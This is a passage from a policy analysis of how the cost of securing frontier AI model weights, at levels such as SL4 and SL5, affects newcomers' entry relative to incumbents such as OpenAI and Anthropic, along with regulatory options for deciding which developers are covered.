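| 2,000 | $800 million | $40 million | $21 million | $41 million |
| 8,000 | $6.8 billion | $85 million | $6 million | $161 million |

Without the diseconomy (β = 1), the company of 500 pays more than 13 times as much per head as the company of 8,000. With it (β = 2), they pay the same per head. The diseconomy closes this gap by raising the larger company's costs. It doesn't reduce the fixed cost F, and the smaller company's total bill rises slightly, from $405 million to $425 million.

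A β of 2 is also a severe assumption. Breach records mostly gave exponents well below 1, though those describe the risk of an incident, not the cost of preventing one. If β were 1.3, security would cost least per employee at about 25,000 staff, three times the headcount OpenAI plans for the end of 2026. The company of 8,000 would then pay about $9 million per hundred staff, and the company of 500 about $82 million.

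Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence illustrate how the diseconomy affects affordability. With a β of 2, the formula gives a bill of $3.2 billion for Anthropic, which has 5,300 staff, and $400 million for Safe Superintelligence, which has about 50. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares, so its bill would be 2.4% of its cash. Safe Superintelligence's would be 5.7% of the $7 billion it has raised. Without the diseconomy, Anthropic's share would be only 0.3%. The diseconomy therefore reduces the newcomer's share from more than 16 times Anthropic's to just over twice, but the newcomer needs $400 million either way.

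The $3.2 billion would still be a noticeable expense for Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11%, so the bill would take more than five months of operating profit. Anthropic could instead protect only a small, isolated unit, which would cost about $400 million for 60 people.

### Is security the cost that decides entry?

A newcomer has to buy a great deal besides security. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. Budgets have since grown. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10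 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion.

| Cost | Amount | $400 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | 80% |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 8% |
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic's computing, at its third-quarter rate | $40 billion a year | 1% |
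| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.8% |

The cost of security looks like a serious obstacle when compared with a single training run, but minor when compared with the budget of a company that competes at the frontier year after year. The larger budget is the better comparison for a newcomer that wants to stay at the frontier, because it must pay for failed experiments as well as the final run. Training was already expensive enough to exclude most firms. An earlier Epoch AI study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the record was still in the hundreds of millions in July 2026, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

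The $400 million is only a guess, and F could be much larger at the highest security level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. But that estimate covers whole data centres, and ordinary ones cost nearly as much. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

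Many site costs also grow with the cluster. Suppose shielding, alarms and tamper-resistant chips add 10% to the price of a data centre. At $38 million per megawatt, a 70-megawatt site for 50,000 chips would cost about $2.7 billion, and its security another $270 million. A company that can raise $2.7 billion can usually raise 10% more, so this cost is unlikely to keep it out. Costs that don't shrink with the cluster, such as custom hardware engineering and specialists who find unknown software flaws, are more likely to keep newcomers out.

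Security costs are the greatest burden for a newcomer that follows the leaders cheaply. Epoch AI points out that if most research spending is exploration, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. If a follower needs $1 billion where the leader spent $5 billion, a security cost F of $400 million adds 40% to the follower's bill and 8% to the leader's.

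But a follower also loses when the leaders improve their security, because it learns from their papers, from people who change jobs and from leaks. If tighter compartments at the leaders forced it to repeat their experiments, its research bill in this example could rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, an increase ten times as large as the one F causes. The leaders can therefore raise the cost of entry by protecting their algorithmic insights, even if nobody requires the follower to protect anything.

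Delay may be a bigger obstacle for newcomers than money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, which they can do only if they have already finished the slow work. A company founded in 2028 could therefore be years behind a rival that began preparing in 2026, even if it had plenty of money.

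State-proof security would also slow research much more than many people in AI expect, according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*. An incumbent with a profitable product can survive a slower year more easily than a newcomer whose investors are waiting for its first model.

### A newcomer that trains but does not sell

A team that keeps its model for its own research has few staff, few suppliers and no customers, so in the cost model it pays the fixed cost F and almost nothing else. It gains the most from staying small, but has no revenue to cover F.

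A small developer has little influence over chip makers, but it may be able to work around this. Current chips lack the protection that Thiergart and colleagues want against attacks that combine several permitted operations to steal data. Instead of waiting for new chips, a developer could run only a restricted set of programs that it has verified cannot leak data, alone or in combination. This needs no help from the chip maker, but it complicates the developer's own engineering, and a small team has fewer engineers to do the work.

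At present, the team could also skip most of the expense. Security is a barrier to entry only if a law, an investor or a customer requires it, or if theft would ruin a company without it. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that competing developers may have an incentive to underinvest in security if they think their rivals are doing the same. A newcomer to such a market can enter cheaply, but its model may be easy to steal.

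### A newcomer that sells widely

Diseconomies help a newcomer more once it has customers, because adding the same number of staff costs a larger company more. In the invented example, growing from 500 staff to 2,000 adds $375 million to the security bill, while hiring 1,500 people at a company of 8,000 adds $2.6 billion.

The larger company might hire anyway, even though the diseconomy would reduce the profit from growing. OpenAI's annual revenue is roughly $6.5 million per employee, according to Epoch AI. If 1,500 new employees each brought in that much, they would add almost $10 billion a year, nearly four times the extra security cost.

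A newcomer that succeeds also stops being small. It takes on resellers and government customers and accumulates old software, and its security cost per head rises too once it has more than 2,000 staff.

### A newcomer that rents a secured site

Renting lets several developers share part of F. Suppose the site accounts for $300 million of the $400 million. If five tenants share it equally, each pays $60 million for the site and $100 million for its own controls, or $160 million before the landlord's profit. A newcomer that rents would then need 60% less money, before that profit, and wouldn't have to wait for a site to be built.

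The landlord still has to build such a site, and its largest tenant will have the most influence over the design. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for two data centre clusters, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so the $300 million in this example is about a week's rent. A tenant that size can ask for shielding, whereas a small one usually has to take what the landlord offers.

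The government could provide secure data centres instead. Nevo proposes SL5 sites that the US government would own and run in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The first would be small pilots that could run models but not do the initial large-scale training. They would handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, house models that turned out after training to need SL5. A newcomer could therefore protect a finished model there before it could train a new one. Whether the later full-scale sites lowered the barrier for newcomers would depend on who got space in them, and the proposal doesn't reserve any for small developers.

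Developers already use other companies' certifications in a similar way. Mitch and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic supply federal agencies through government-approved clouds, and so don't have to apply the full set of required controls to the systems where they develop their models. This saves a small supplier a lot of work, but the certificate doesn't cover the development systems, and an attacker can steal the weights from there.

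### What security rules have done to small firms

The RAND governance report examines rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence contracting, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees were especially likely to describe the rules for classified information and defence contractors' cybersecurity as significant barriers to government work. Costs continue after a firm first complies, because it must keep upgrading systems, updating plans, training staff and undergoing assessments. Some small firms gave up defence work altogether.

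More flexible rules don't necessarily help. Under detailed rules, a firm has to install specified controls whether or not they suit it. Flexible rules let it choose the cheapest way to reach a required result, but it then needs experts to assess its risks and defend its plan. Smaller health care providers struggled with such assessments. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left so little doubt.

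Letting small firms certify themselves is cheaper still, but it has a poor record. The Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors, which adds back some of the cost that self-certification saved.

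This is good evidence that fixed compliance costs can keep small firms out of a market, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, because a 40-person defence supplier may have a few million dollars while a frontier developer of the same size may have several billion. RAND also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers and lacked the data to say which kinds of rules produce the best security.

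### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Provos (2026) makes the incumbents' advantage argument most directly, in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*. Anthropic has proposed federal rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Covered developers would have to undergo outside evaluations and report regularly, and courts could fine them or pause their releases. Provos argues that Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and safety teams, so a law requiring them would turn an existing expense into a barrier against rivals.

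The thresholds would exempt most start-ups. Provos replies that they would apply to a challenger just as it became a serious competitor, and that the research spending test could apply before it had any revenue. This objection has some merit. If crossing the $1 billion research spending threshold added $400 million in security costs, those costs would equal 40% of the newcomer's yearly research budget, compared with about 1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing. Some developers would keep their research spending at $990 million to avoid the duties. Phasing in the duties over several years would remove much of that incentive.

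But Provos is writing about evaluations and releases, and the argument applies less well to protecting weights. Available estimates still put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Their existing security would not give them an advantage over newcomers under a law requiring SL4, because they don't yet meet that level and would have to change how thousands of people already work. This is the counterargument's strongest point against the claim that security favours incumbents. Large developers would probably prefer a rule close to what they already do.

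They are well placed to ask for one. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, and decision-makers from AI developers, chip makers and data centre companies helped set its direction. Their expertise improves the standard. Thiergart and colleagues invite comments from anyone, but a company that doesn't exist yet can't tell them which requirements would keep it out.

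A newcomer can also avoid the cost of guarding its weights by publishing them. Provos found that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model listed at $1.40 per million input tokens, could carry out a complete software exploit. Anthropic's Fable 5 is listed at $10. Security explains little of that price gap, but a rule requiring every American developer to protect its weights would stop American newcomers from entering the market this cheaply, while foreign competitors still could.

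### Company size, training compute or exposure

A rule needs some test of which developers it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favour a test of company size, such as whether a company spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that this would spare small firms and reduce pressure towards market concentration. A company-level test also suits security, because a developer can lose an algorithmic secret or fail to vet an employee without any change in its models.

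The RAND governance report's most demanding option instead sorts developers by the computing used for training. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against states and accept audits and government break-in tests. A team of 50 that trained such a model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that training compute is a poor guide to danger, because OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Developers could also adjust their training to stay just below the threshold.

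RAND's option would cap fines at a share of yearly revenue, such as 2%, to ease the burden. At 2%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe at most $400 million, and one with no revenue would owe nothing. Only the regulator's power to suspend training or releases would then put much pressure on a newcomer. A suspension could put a company with a single model out of business.

An exposure rule would be based on the number of people who can reach the weights, the number of copies and hosts, and other things that make theft easier. The US rules for chemical plants, whose legal authority expired in 2023, are a partial precedent because they applied only to sites holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. An AI rule could cover only models valuable or dangerous enough to need protection, then set duties according to each model's exposure.

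| Invented developer | Company spends over $1 billion | Model trained above 10²⁶ operations | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 staff, sells through several clouds | Covered | Covered | Heaviest duties |
| 50 staff, one isolated site, spends $1.2 billion | Covered | Covered | Lightest duties |
| 300 staff, spends $300 million, copies at 40 customers | Exempt | Exempt if its model is small | Heavy duties if its model is dangerous |

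Such a rule would turn a small team's security advantage into a commercial one. In the earlier invented comparison of insider risk, the large developer had a weighted total of 160 and the team of 50 had 49. A limit of 50 on that total would let the small team continue as it was, while the large developer would have to cut its total by more than two-thirds. It could do so by removing people's access or withdrawing copies from partners.

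Exposure is harder to measure than spending, though. The dispute over Anthropic's insiders showed how much the count depends on who is defined as an insider, and a legal limit would give companies a reason to choose the narrowest definition. The rule could also discourage outside evaluation if every evaluator counted towards the limit, so it would need an exception for evaluators who work under strict controls.

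It could not replace F either, because even a team of 50 people at one site has to defend against capable states. Any exposure rule aimed at SL4 would need a minimum standard for everyone, and the newcomer would have to pay to meet it.

### Lowering the fixed cost

Government can reduce F by paying once for something that every developer needs. Mitch and colleagues note that US agencies already give defence contractors free penetration tests, and suggest doing the same for AI developers. Nevo proposes that government researchers develop ways for companies without specialists to prove that software is secure, and that agencies share their methods for making hardware tamper-resistant.

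If such help saved each developer $200 million, the company of 500 in the first example would pay $225 million instead of $425 million, a cut of 47%. The company of 8,000 would save the same amount, or only 3% of its bill.
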